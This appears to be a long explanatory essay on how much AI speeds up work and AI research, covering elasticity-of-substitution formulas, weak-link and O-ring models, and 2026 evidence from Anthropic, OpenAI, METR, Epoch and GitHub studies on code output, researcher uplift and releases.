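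To get from hours to value, start with a small improvement. If coding takes half the week and speeds up by 1%, it frees half a percent of the week. A person who had divided their time well was getting equal value from the last hour of each activity, so the freed time is worth about the same wherever they spend it, and they gain half a percent. A tenfold speedup is a long series of such small steps, with coding's share of the week moving a little at each one. Adding them up gives:

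U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

Here U is the uplift in value and b is the share of time spent on coding before AI. Cunningham derives this formula for anyone whose work AI partly speeds up, and Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies it to AI research. When s = 0, the outer exponent is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at s = 1, but U approaches g^b as s approaches 1.

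For the researcher who used to code for half the week and now codes ten times as fast, the result depends heavily on s:

| Elasticity s | Uplift in value | Coding's share of the week with AI | Amount of code produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82x | 9% | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 2.31x | 24% | 4.8x |
| 1 | 3.16x | 50% | 10x |
| 2 | 5.5x | 91% | 18x |

An elasticity of 0 describes research in which each study needs exactly one program, such as a series of replications that each follow a fixed plan. Extra code adds nothing until someone has planned another study.

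At 0.5, extra code has some use. The researcher can add robustness checks or run a variant that used to be too much trouble, but each addition is worth much less than the one before. The researcher spends most of the saved time on planning and reading.

With s = 1, the researcher still codes for half the week and runs ten times as many experiments. Each doubling of the number of experiments raises the value of the work by the same percentage.

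An elasticity of 2 describes research by trial and error. The researcher has the agent try all of a hundred settings instead of working out which is likely to succeed. Because code is quick to produce, the researcher substitutes it for thought and spends nearly the whole week producing it.

Whether s is above or below 1 matters most when AI becomes very fast. If s is below 1, the overall speedup has a limit even if coding takes no time. For this researcher, the limit is 2x at s = 0 and 4x at s = 0.5. There is no limit if s is 1 or higher. Much of the argument about bottlenecks is about whether this elasticity is above or below 1.

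The formula uses the share of time a task took before AI, and using today's share instead can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham works out the gain when AI makes 10% of someone's work five times as fast. If the 10% is the share before AI, the gain is 8.7% at s = 0, where tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, and 40% at s = 2, where they easily replace each other. If it is the share after AI, the gain is 40% at s = 0 and 8.7% at s = 2. At s = 0, a task that still takes 10% of the time after a fivefold speedup must have taken about 36% before, so AI has saved a lot of time. At s = 2, it must have taken only about 2%, and the person now spends more of their time on it because AI made it faster. Someone who asks AI users only how they spend their time now can't tell these cases apart.

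The formula also treats s as constant, which is risky when the speedup is large. Cunningham compares AI to a machine that turns lead into gold. If gold were as cheap as lead, people would start making ordinary things out of it, and their behavior at today's price doesn't show how much they would gain. The formula would predict a small benefit at any moderate elasticity, because people now spend almost nothing on gold. For speedups of this kind, Cunningham recommends tracking how the time people spend on a task changes at each step as the task gets faster.

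### Hulten's theorem and the estimate for Claude

Economists call the small-step rule Hulten's theorem when they apply it to a whole economy. A small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the gain times the activity's share of the economy, whatever the elasticity.

Tamkin and McCrory used the theorem to reach the earlier estimate that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. The 80% time saving, a fivefold speedup, comes from Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*. Claude read 100,000 conversations for that study and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. Tamkin and McCrory assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. Multiplying the 11% share of work by the natural logarithm of 5 gives about 0.18, or an extra 1.8% a year over ten years if the whole economy adopts AI as good as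 that of late 2025.

The logarithm comes from adding up small steps while the share of time stays at 11%, which happens only if the elasticity, s, is 1. For an initial share of 11% and a fivefold speedup, the general formula gives a gain of 10% at s = 0, 19% at s = 1 (the 0.18 expressed as an ordinary percentage) and 44% at s = 2, so the choice of elasticity alone can change the estimate fourfold.

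METR suspects that the fivefold speedup holds only for the jobs people choose to bring to Claude. If it applied to only a fifth of the work people previously did in each category of task, the gain would be about 3.5%, even if people still spent 11% of their time on those categories, as the calculation requires. METR points out that an arbitrarily large speedup on the requests people make can come with an arbitrarily small gain in value.

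Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see the time people spend checking and polishing Claude's work outside the conversation, and that randomized trials had usually found smaller savings. Its 17% estimate also leaves out better models, faster innovation and the reorganisation of firms, all of which would raise it. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

### Weak links in the economy

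Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks the elasticity is well below 1 for the economy as a whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, steps that Jones calls weak links.

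Jones also estimates that unlimited software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of its economy. Amdahl's law gives the same figure, since 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's examples, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs to production, and output rises by 19%. Amdahl's law would allow output to double if half of all inputs became free.

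In the full model, from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), people or machines can do each task and firms use whichever is cheaper, but the economy needs every task. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They argue that estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and that the elasticity between tasks should be lower because firms that replace labour with capital can also change which tasks machines do.

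They also look at computers' share of income in American business, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing became vastly cheaper. If cheap computing could easily replace other things, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose. The fall is good evidence that s was below 1. But in the late 1990s the share had risen from about 3.7%, while computing was also getting cheaper. A constant elasticity below 1 can't explain that rise by itself. Firms were presumably finding new uses for computers faster than the old ones became cheap.

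Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken on no new tasks. In terms of Amdahl's law, most of the growth came from raising b, the share of work that machines do, and relatively little came from raising g on work they already did.

Their forecasts depend on how fast that share rises. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario is too slow. That scenario has growth of 13% by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because automation will remove the weak links sooner.

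An elasticity of substitution for the whole economy is also a poor guide to one researcher's week. Software can't replace food, however cheap it becomes, but a researcher may well be able to run more experiments instead of thinking harder about which one to run.

### Jobs in which quality multiplies

Quality can also be a bottleneck. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed in the cold, although nearly everything else on board worked. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built on this idea with a model in which the qualities of all the steps in production multiply, so one bad step reduces the value of the good ones.

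In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Imas works through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* For example, suppose a job has four tasks, the working day has eight hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The worker spends two hours on each task, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

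AI now takes over two of the tasks and does them exactly as well as the worker did. The worker can spend four hours on each of the other two, so output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. If AI did its tasks half as well, with a quality of 1, output would stay at 16 because the worker's extra time on the other tasks would exactly offset the lower quality. With a quality of 0.5, output would fall to 4, a quarter of its level without AI. Timing only the two automated tasks would show a large speedup in all three cases.

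When AI raises output from 16 to 64, researcher uplift is 1.41x, because the worker would need about 11.3 hours instead of 8 to reach 64 without AI. This is less than the fourfold gain in output because, in this model, doubling the worker's hours would multiply output by sixteen. It is also less than the 2x that Amdahl's law gives when half the work takes no time, because Amdahl's law assumes that the person can get more of everything, while here the AI's half of the job is no better than before.

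Automating one task also changes the value of automating another, so Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt AI for several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. The tasks left to people become more valuable, and pay can rise. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses Dario Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Its example is a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can put more care into strategy. Whether this leads to better jobs for lawyers or just fewer lawyers depends partly on how much more legal work clients want when it gets cheaper.

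Some evidence from before the current AI systems suggests that the tasks left after automation become more valuable. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied job advertisements and argue that employers ask for more detailed skills after they automate. But advertisements only show what employers want, and an employer may ask for better judgment without giving anyone more time to exercise it.

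### Ways around a bottleneck

Critics of these models think people are much better at working around a bottleneck than a low elasticity implies. The simplest way is to drop the slow task. The OpenAI team did this when it stopped holding office hours for broken experiments because agents had made the sessions unnecessary. If the researcher with 20 hours of other work could drop 5 of those hours, the overall speedup would rise from 1.82x to 2.35x with no improvement in AI.

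People can also give AI several consecutive steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models the strictest kind of bottleneck, a sequence in which every step is necessary and no step can replace another, and lets firms choose which neighbouring steps to give to AI as a chain. Suppose an agent is good at cleaning data and plotting results but slightly worse than a person at the statistical test in between. If a person does the test, someone has to check the cleaned data, run the test and then brief the agent again. It may cost the firm less to let the agent do all three steps and check the result once. AI then does the test even though a person would do it better, whereas a firm that compared AI with people one task at a time would give the test to a person.

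In this model, the gain depends on how many steps AI can do and where they are in the workflow. Two adjacent steps give a larger gain than two separated by a step that a person does. Improvements in AI may therefore bring little benefit until AI can do a step that joins two chains of automated steps, at which point the benefit is large. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. This is consistent with chaining, but neighbouring steps also tend to be similar, so AI may just be good at both.

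In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the main reasons to expect faster growth. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks by a fixed rule, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. AI may also act as a supply of digital workers that grows much faster than the human workforce. The model also has either a person or a machine do each task, although people often use AI to help with slow tasks. If AI made the researcher's other 20 hours of work just 1.1 times as fast, the overall speedup would rise from 1.82x to 1.98x, as much as if it made coding 100 times as fast instead of 10. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

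The overall gain also depends on how quickly people can move to tasks that AI hasn't taken over. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks, which weakens the bottleneck there. If they move slowly, the bottleneck holds back growth for longer. In a research group, a programmer who can't yet judge experiments can't take over that work from the person who does it, no matter how much of the programmer's time AI frees.

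AI can also create new bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks complement each other, adding a new one can lower output, because output then depends on that task too. For example, people now have to check the code that agents write.

### What time shares reveal

These views make different predictions about how people spend their week. When a task gets cheaper, its share of working time falls if s is below 1, stays constant if s equals 1 and rises if s is above 1. With a good estimate of g, one can also calculate the elasticity. Take the ratio of coding hours to other hours with AI, divide it by the ratio before AI, and call the result r:

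s = 1 + ln r / ln g

If coding becomes ten times as fast and its share of the week falls from 50% to 24%, r is about 0.32 and s is 0.5. The value of s depends on g, so the same fall would give an s of about 0.3 with a fivefold speedup and about 0.7 with a thirtyfold speedup. All three values are below 1, so a fall in coding's share indicates that s is below 1 even when the size of the speedup is uncertain.

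The amount of output is another check. With a strict bottleneck, someone who used to spend half the week coding can never use more than twice as much code. Kwa makes a similar argument from the growth in Anthropic's code, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Time shares are hard to measure. The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues spent a smaller share of their time writing code when they could use AI, but they also spent time prompting the model and checking its output. If that time counts as coding, coding's share may not have fallen. People may also code more because they enjoy working with agents, which would make s look higher than it is. And if they have switched to easier jobs within the same category, as METR suspects of Claude's users, the speedup on the old work may be much smaller than a constant share implies.

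Gans asks for records of how people in an occupation divide their time before and after they adopt AI, and for measures of how well they do the remaining tasks. Cunningham suggests a cheaper experiment in which researchers make AI slightly less convenient and see which tasks people stop doing. They could delay a chatbot's answers, or have people solve a tedious puzzle for a few minutes before each task. If a five-minute wait is enough to make someone give up a literature review that would take eight hours without AI, the review was worth far less than eight hours to them.

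## How much has AI sped up research inside the companies that build it?

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can use stronger models than the public can, so a large effect of AI on research should show up there early. Both companies published figures in 2026, but none comes from a randomized trial. Most count lines of code, agent hours or experiments, which are easier to measure than research progress. Estimating a speedup from these counts requires assumptions about how research works, and people who accept the same counts still disagree about the speedup.

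### Code and staff polls at Anthropic

From 2021 to 2024, the amount of code each engineer at Anthropic merged per day stayed about constant. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude wrote only a few percent of merged code before February 2025 and, by Anthropic's count, more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes automatically generated files that no person wrote.

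These are counts of lines, and the company's evidence on quality is weaker. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. The company says this work would normally take two or three days.

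In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about 4x. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many tasks done only because AI makes them easy, but not needless extras within a project. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate their gains. Anthropic still considers it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

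In METR's (2026) survey, technical workers reported a median gain in value of only 1.4x to 2x. If Anthropic's researchers misjudged their speed by as much as the programmers in METR's first trial did, their 4x estimate would fall to about 2.7x, though this correction is as rough here as it was for the survey.

In an earlier Anthropic survey about the model Opus 4.6, 16 staff reported an average gain of about 2.5x, with answers from 1.3x to 8x. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey for its small sample and doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. It also says the survey may have led staff to understate the model's abilities. The survey asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and its opening line told staff that the company would use their answers to decide whether to rule out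 a level of risk. Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers suggested the highest capability, and afterwards reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Staff may therefore overstate how much faster AI makes them and understate what it could do alone.

As engineers at Anthropic merged more code, human code review became a bottleneck. An automated reviewer built on Claude now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, leaving the rest for people to catch. The company describes a similar problem outside engineering, where staff now produce many more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue.

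### Agent time at OpenAI

OpenAI measured how much its research staff use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work.

This ratio measures how long agents work, so it can't be read as an uplift of 3.1x. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday to it, while one that does two days of human work in an hour adds only an eighth of a day. "Researcher" also covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

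Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research output. In August 2026, the number of experiments at OpenAI per person running them reached its highest level in records going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI's compute also grew substantially over the period, and researchers with more compute would run more experiments even without agents.

People still steer much of this work, both in high-level planning and while agents carry it out. Agents succeeded more often as the year went on, but someone had stepped in at least once in over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a one-line correction or a long debugging session, so this figure doesn't show how much time people spent. A researcher with four agents also has to divide their attention among any that need help.

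An unplanned event at OpenAI gives some evidence that compute was limiting its researchers more than code was. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors devoted to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the free processors and made up about 85% of the drop, so they apparently had plenty of other experiments to run. However, some of the extra runs may have been low-priority work that filled idle machines.

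OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository, so outsiders can examine its developers' work. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Epoch adapted a method METR had used for transcripts and had three language models estimate how long each pull request would have taken without AI. It took the middle estimate for each pull request and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

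In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days included at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than anyone could do in a day without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier, when Epoch had data on only 101 contributor-days, and about 1% in the second half of 2025. The share of days with at least 12 hours of estimated work rose from 7% in late 2025 to 25%.

Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because Cadillac tasks inflate them too. The estimates are also rough, since on the typical pull request the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. A consistent error would distort the trend less than the level, so the growth in very long days is better evidence than the 8% figure. Even in the latest quarter, three-quarters of days contained less than 12 hours of estimated work.

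### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa asks how much researcher uplift would produce an eightfold rise in code. The calculation uses the general formula given earlier for the uplift, U. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the coding speedup, g, or the elasticity, s. But the company has published a quantity that depends on both, the growth in code output, M:

M = g × (coding's share of the week with AI ÷ its share before) = g^s / U^(s−1)

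Once M is fixed at 8, each value of s allows only one value of g, and therefore only one uplift. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else:

| Elasticity s | Coding speedup needed | Coding's share of the week with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
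| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row. If s is 0.5, extra code is of limited use, so researchers shift time from coding to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding 23 times as fast, which would free nearly all the time they used to spend on it. If s is 2, code can replace other work, so researchers spend most of the week coding, and a coding speedup of less than five is enough to explain the eightfold rise. This smaller speedup produces about the same overall gain because each extra piece of code is worth more.

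This stability is partly luck. Near s = 1, the effect of s on the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. If code output grew to 64 times its old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.8x at s = 0.5 and 17x at s = 2, so the method will become less informative if the trend continues.

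The eightfold rise also counts against a strict bottleneck, which would have capped the growth in code at twofold. Kwa finds the speedup and time share in the table implausible even at an s of 0.3, and concludes that s is at least 0.5. This conclusion assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. Someone confident that s is low could conclude from the same data that Anthropic's staff write far more code than they can use.

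The answer is much more sensitive to b, the share of time that people used to spend coding. Kwa sets b at 50%, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable, but is very unsure about it. At s = 1 the uplift is 8^b, which is 1.9x if coding took 30% of the week and 4.3x if it took 70%. A record of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2024 would therefore narrow the estimate more than a better guess at the elasticity.

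AI also probably speeds up writing simple code more than writing code where mistakes are costly. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and giving high-stakes work a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, so if low-stakes code were 8 times as fast to write, high-stakes code would be twice as fast. If people used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines implies speedups of about 23x for low-stakes code and 2.8x for high-stakes code, which gives an uplift of 2.49x. Other plausible splits give between 2.33x and 2.66x, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

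### How much of the new code matters

These calculations assume that a line of code from 2026 is equivalent to one from before 2025. Kwa discusses three ways this assumption could be wrong by enough to bring the uplift below 2x.

AI may write more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Adjusting for the middle estimate, 1.83, would reduce the eightfold increase in output to 4.4x and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x, though the trial involved few people and much older models. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. Output then more than tripled within two quarters, and the newer models did not seem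 much wordier.

The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. METR's staff have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. An earlier Anthropic study, based on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, describes safety teams using Claude to build visual displays of their data. These displays probably help, but few researchers would have spent days coding them by hand. Still, if people spend their time well, they must expect such code to have some value. If AI cuts a side project from 25 hours to one, someone who chooses it over an hour of core work must expect the whole project to be worth at least as much as that hour. Per hour of unaided effort, that is at least a twenty-fifth of the value of core work.

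But people may not spend their time well. Building things with agents can be fun, and someone who enjoys it may keep going after finishing the useful work. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should inflate the count by a roughly constant factor.

Kwa thinks two other explanations are less likely. AI might have sped up a small amount of trivial coding enormously and the rest hardly at all, but Anthropic's engineers now write very little code of any kind by hand. The group the company averages over might also have changed. It includes anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, but Kwa sees no sign of this.

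The 2.5x estimate may also be too low. The model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate from the simplest version would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. The eightfold figure is an average for the quarter, and output was probably higher by the end.

Nate Rush of METR, who worked on its first trial, disputes Kwa's conclusion. He agrees that an uplift of 2x is plausible but thinks a single metric can't justify much confidence in it. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that, after adjusting for this, about half of it might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much real code, for which Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

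That is very close to the 1.55x that Greenblatt guessed for Anthropic in April 2026, in the Redwood Research post on Mythos. Greenblatt guessed about 1.75x for research engineering alone, and thought well-informed employees would put the overall figure nearer 1.5x than 4x. Greenblatt did not derive these numbers from code output, but in Kwa's simplest model a 1.55x speedup corresponds to 2.4 times as much useful code. The difference in dates explains little of the gap between Greenblatt's guess and the estimate from code output, since the first quarter's 5.8-fold output would already give a 2.4x speedup in that model.

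How much of the new code is useful could therefore explain most of the gap between 1.55x and 2.5x. Anthropic could investigate this by taking samples of code from 2024 and 2026, having a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and comparing what is left. Reviewers could then judge how much of the remaining code served a research project. Until someone does this, an uplift of about 1.5x to 2.5x in spring 2026 seems reasonable, and 4x seems unlikely. Greenblatt would take a true 4x very seriously because it would cut the expected wait for AI that can fully automate coding from about four years to 1.3.

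### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if all researchers worked four times as fast, AI would not improve four times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of AI research combines the two:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both people's speed and their compute would double the speed of research. If people worked 4x as fast with the same compute, research would speed up by only 4^0.55, or about 2.15x.

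Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research into better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which would grow at the same rate however fast the researchers worked. A 2.15x speedup in that research would therefore speed up overall progress by (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75x.

The two exponents are guesses, and so is the split between research and larger training runs. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the compute exponent making up the difference. The choice changes the result considerably:

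| Researcher uplift | Overall progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt) | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x (Kwa) | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |

Overall progress doubles only if the staff's own estimate is right and labour matters more than Greenblatt expects. With Greenblatt's preferred exponents, doubling would require an uplift of about 5.3x. That threshold is also very uncertain, since it would be 3.7x with a labour exponent of 0.7 and 21x with 0.3.

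Anthropic gave a much higher threshold in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. It estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2x, and that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times the 4x that staff reported. Under a simple power law, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, so a 4x uplift would speed up overall progress by about 1.3x.

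Greenblatt is very sceptical of the 40x figure. Either Anthropic has a private model that differs sharply from the published ones, or it doesn't take its staff's 4x figure literally. Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's card mentions that each further improvement takes more research effort, while Greenblatt's formula gives the pace at a single moment and leaves this out.

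More compute can also speed up research without any help from AI. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which, using Greenblatt's exponent, multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, AI research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two. Only the part due to AI counts toward Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company could therefore develop AI much faster than before and still correctly report that AI had not doubled its pace.

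### Whether progress itself has accelerated

Anthropic's narrow tests show large gains. In one, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model so that the code runs faster. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview sped it up about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speedup in real training.

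Anthropic sees a much smaller effect on progress as a whole. According to the Mythos Preview card, as quoted by Kwa, AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and the gains were mostly in engineering execution, not research judgment. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than people had thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the contributions that staff claimed, so it may have missed others that nobody noticed.

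Anthropic's index of model abilities, which combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, rose faster than before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. The later trend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between them. The company interviewed the people responsible for the advances and concluded that human research had produced them without significant help from AI. It describes the interviews as its most direct evidence but concedes that they are also the evidence it can least support in public.

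Anthropic also argues that any speedup would have come from earlier models, so it would be weak evidence about Mythos Preview's own effect. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but with less confidence than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. One of the company's internal tests gives a model a past snapshot of its code, logs and messages and asks it to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

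The Mythos 5.1 system card again reports no sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic found that its newer models had improved at about the old rate, and it now treats the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time increase. METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, suspected the 4x estimates for Mythos Preview were too high but expected Mythos 5.1 to help researchers more.

AI could be speeding up researchers substantially even if overall progress is steady. Anthropic believes that its use of AI has been a key factor in *maintaining* its current pace. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, researchers might need to work 1.5 or 2 times as fast just to keep up that pace. The company's measures also lag behind events, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

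## Where does the saved time go?

A developer who saves an hour of coding can write more code, check code or do work that AI hasn't sped up. Software is a good field for studying which of these happens, because developers leave a record at each stage of production. They write lines of code in files, bundle related changes into a *commit*, submit commits for review as a *pull request*, and package the project as a *release* that people can install.

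### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people in a control group from the same year would have been using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that a developer supervises; and agents that work alone and hand back a finished pull request.

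The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the early experimenting had died down. The middle column comes from a model explained below.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted model | All three tools, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 150% |
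| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 30% |

With all three kinds of tool, developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases.

Developers chose when to adopt AI, and people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could explain some of the rise in commits. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Subscribers to a paid GitHub plan showed no lasting rise in commits, while people who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on any machine, made 23% more commits. Supervised agents alone were associated with a 109% rise, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of it.

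The estimate for releases is less certain. Releases rose 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of the two other supervised agents, with wide margins of error. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that releases monthly may keep to that schedule and put twice as much into each version.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, applied to one stage after another. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, for example in reviewing changes or deciding which ones belong together. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the developers' effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of:

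[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, and the previous stage's output has a weight of 0.75. Demirer and colleagues fitted both numbers to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Its users wrote 3.28 times as many lines, and the formula gives 1.54 times as many files for that increase. Applying the formula to 1.54 gives 1.30 times as many commits, and three more rounds give 1.09 times as many releases.

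In this model, writing code even faster would add almost no releases. If code were unlimited, A^(−3) would fall to zero, files would grow by 59%, and releases would still grow by only 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by about 20%, so they presumably help with later stages too, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. The fit is only loose evidence for an elasticity of 0.25, because it assumes that developers spend none of their saved time on the later stages, which they could.

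Releasing more software also doesn't guarantee that more people will use it. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. Yet the total ratings or downloads that each month's releases received in their first three months did not rise. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

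Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might not rise much even if the new ones were better. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell directly to other businesses.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached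 its target in the tenth month.

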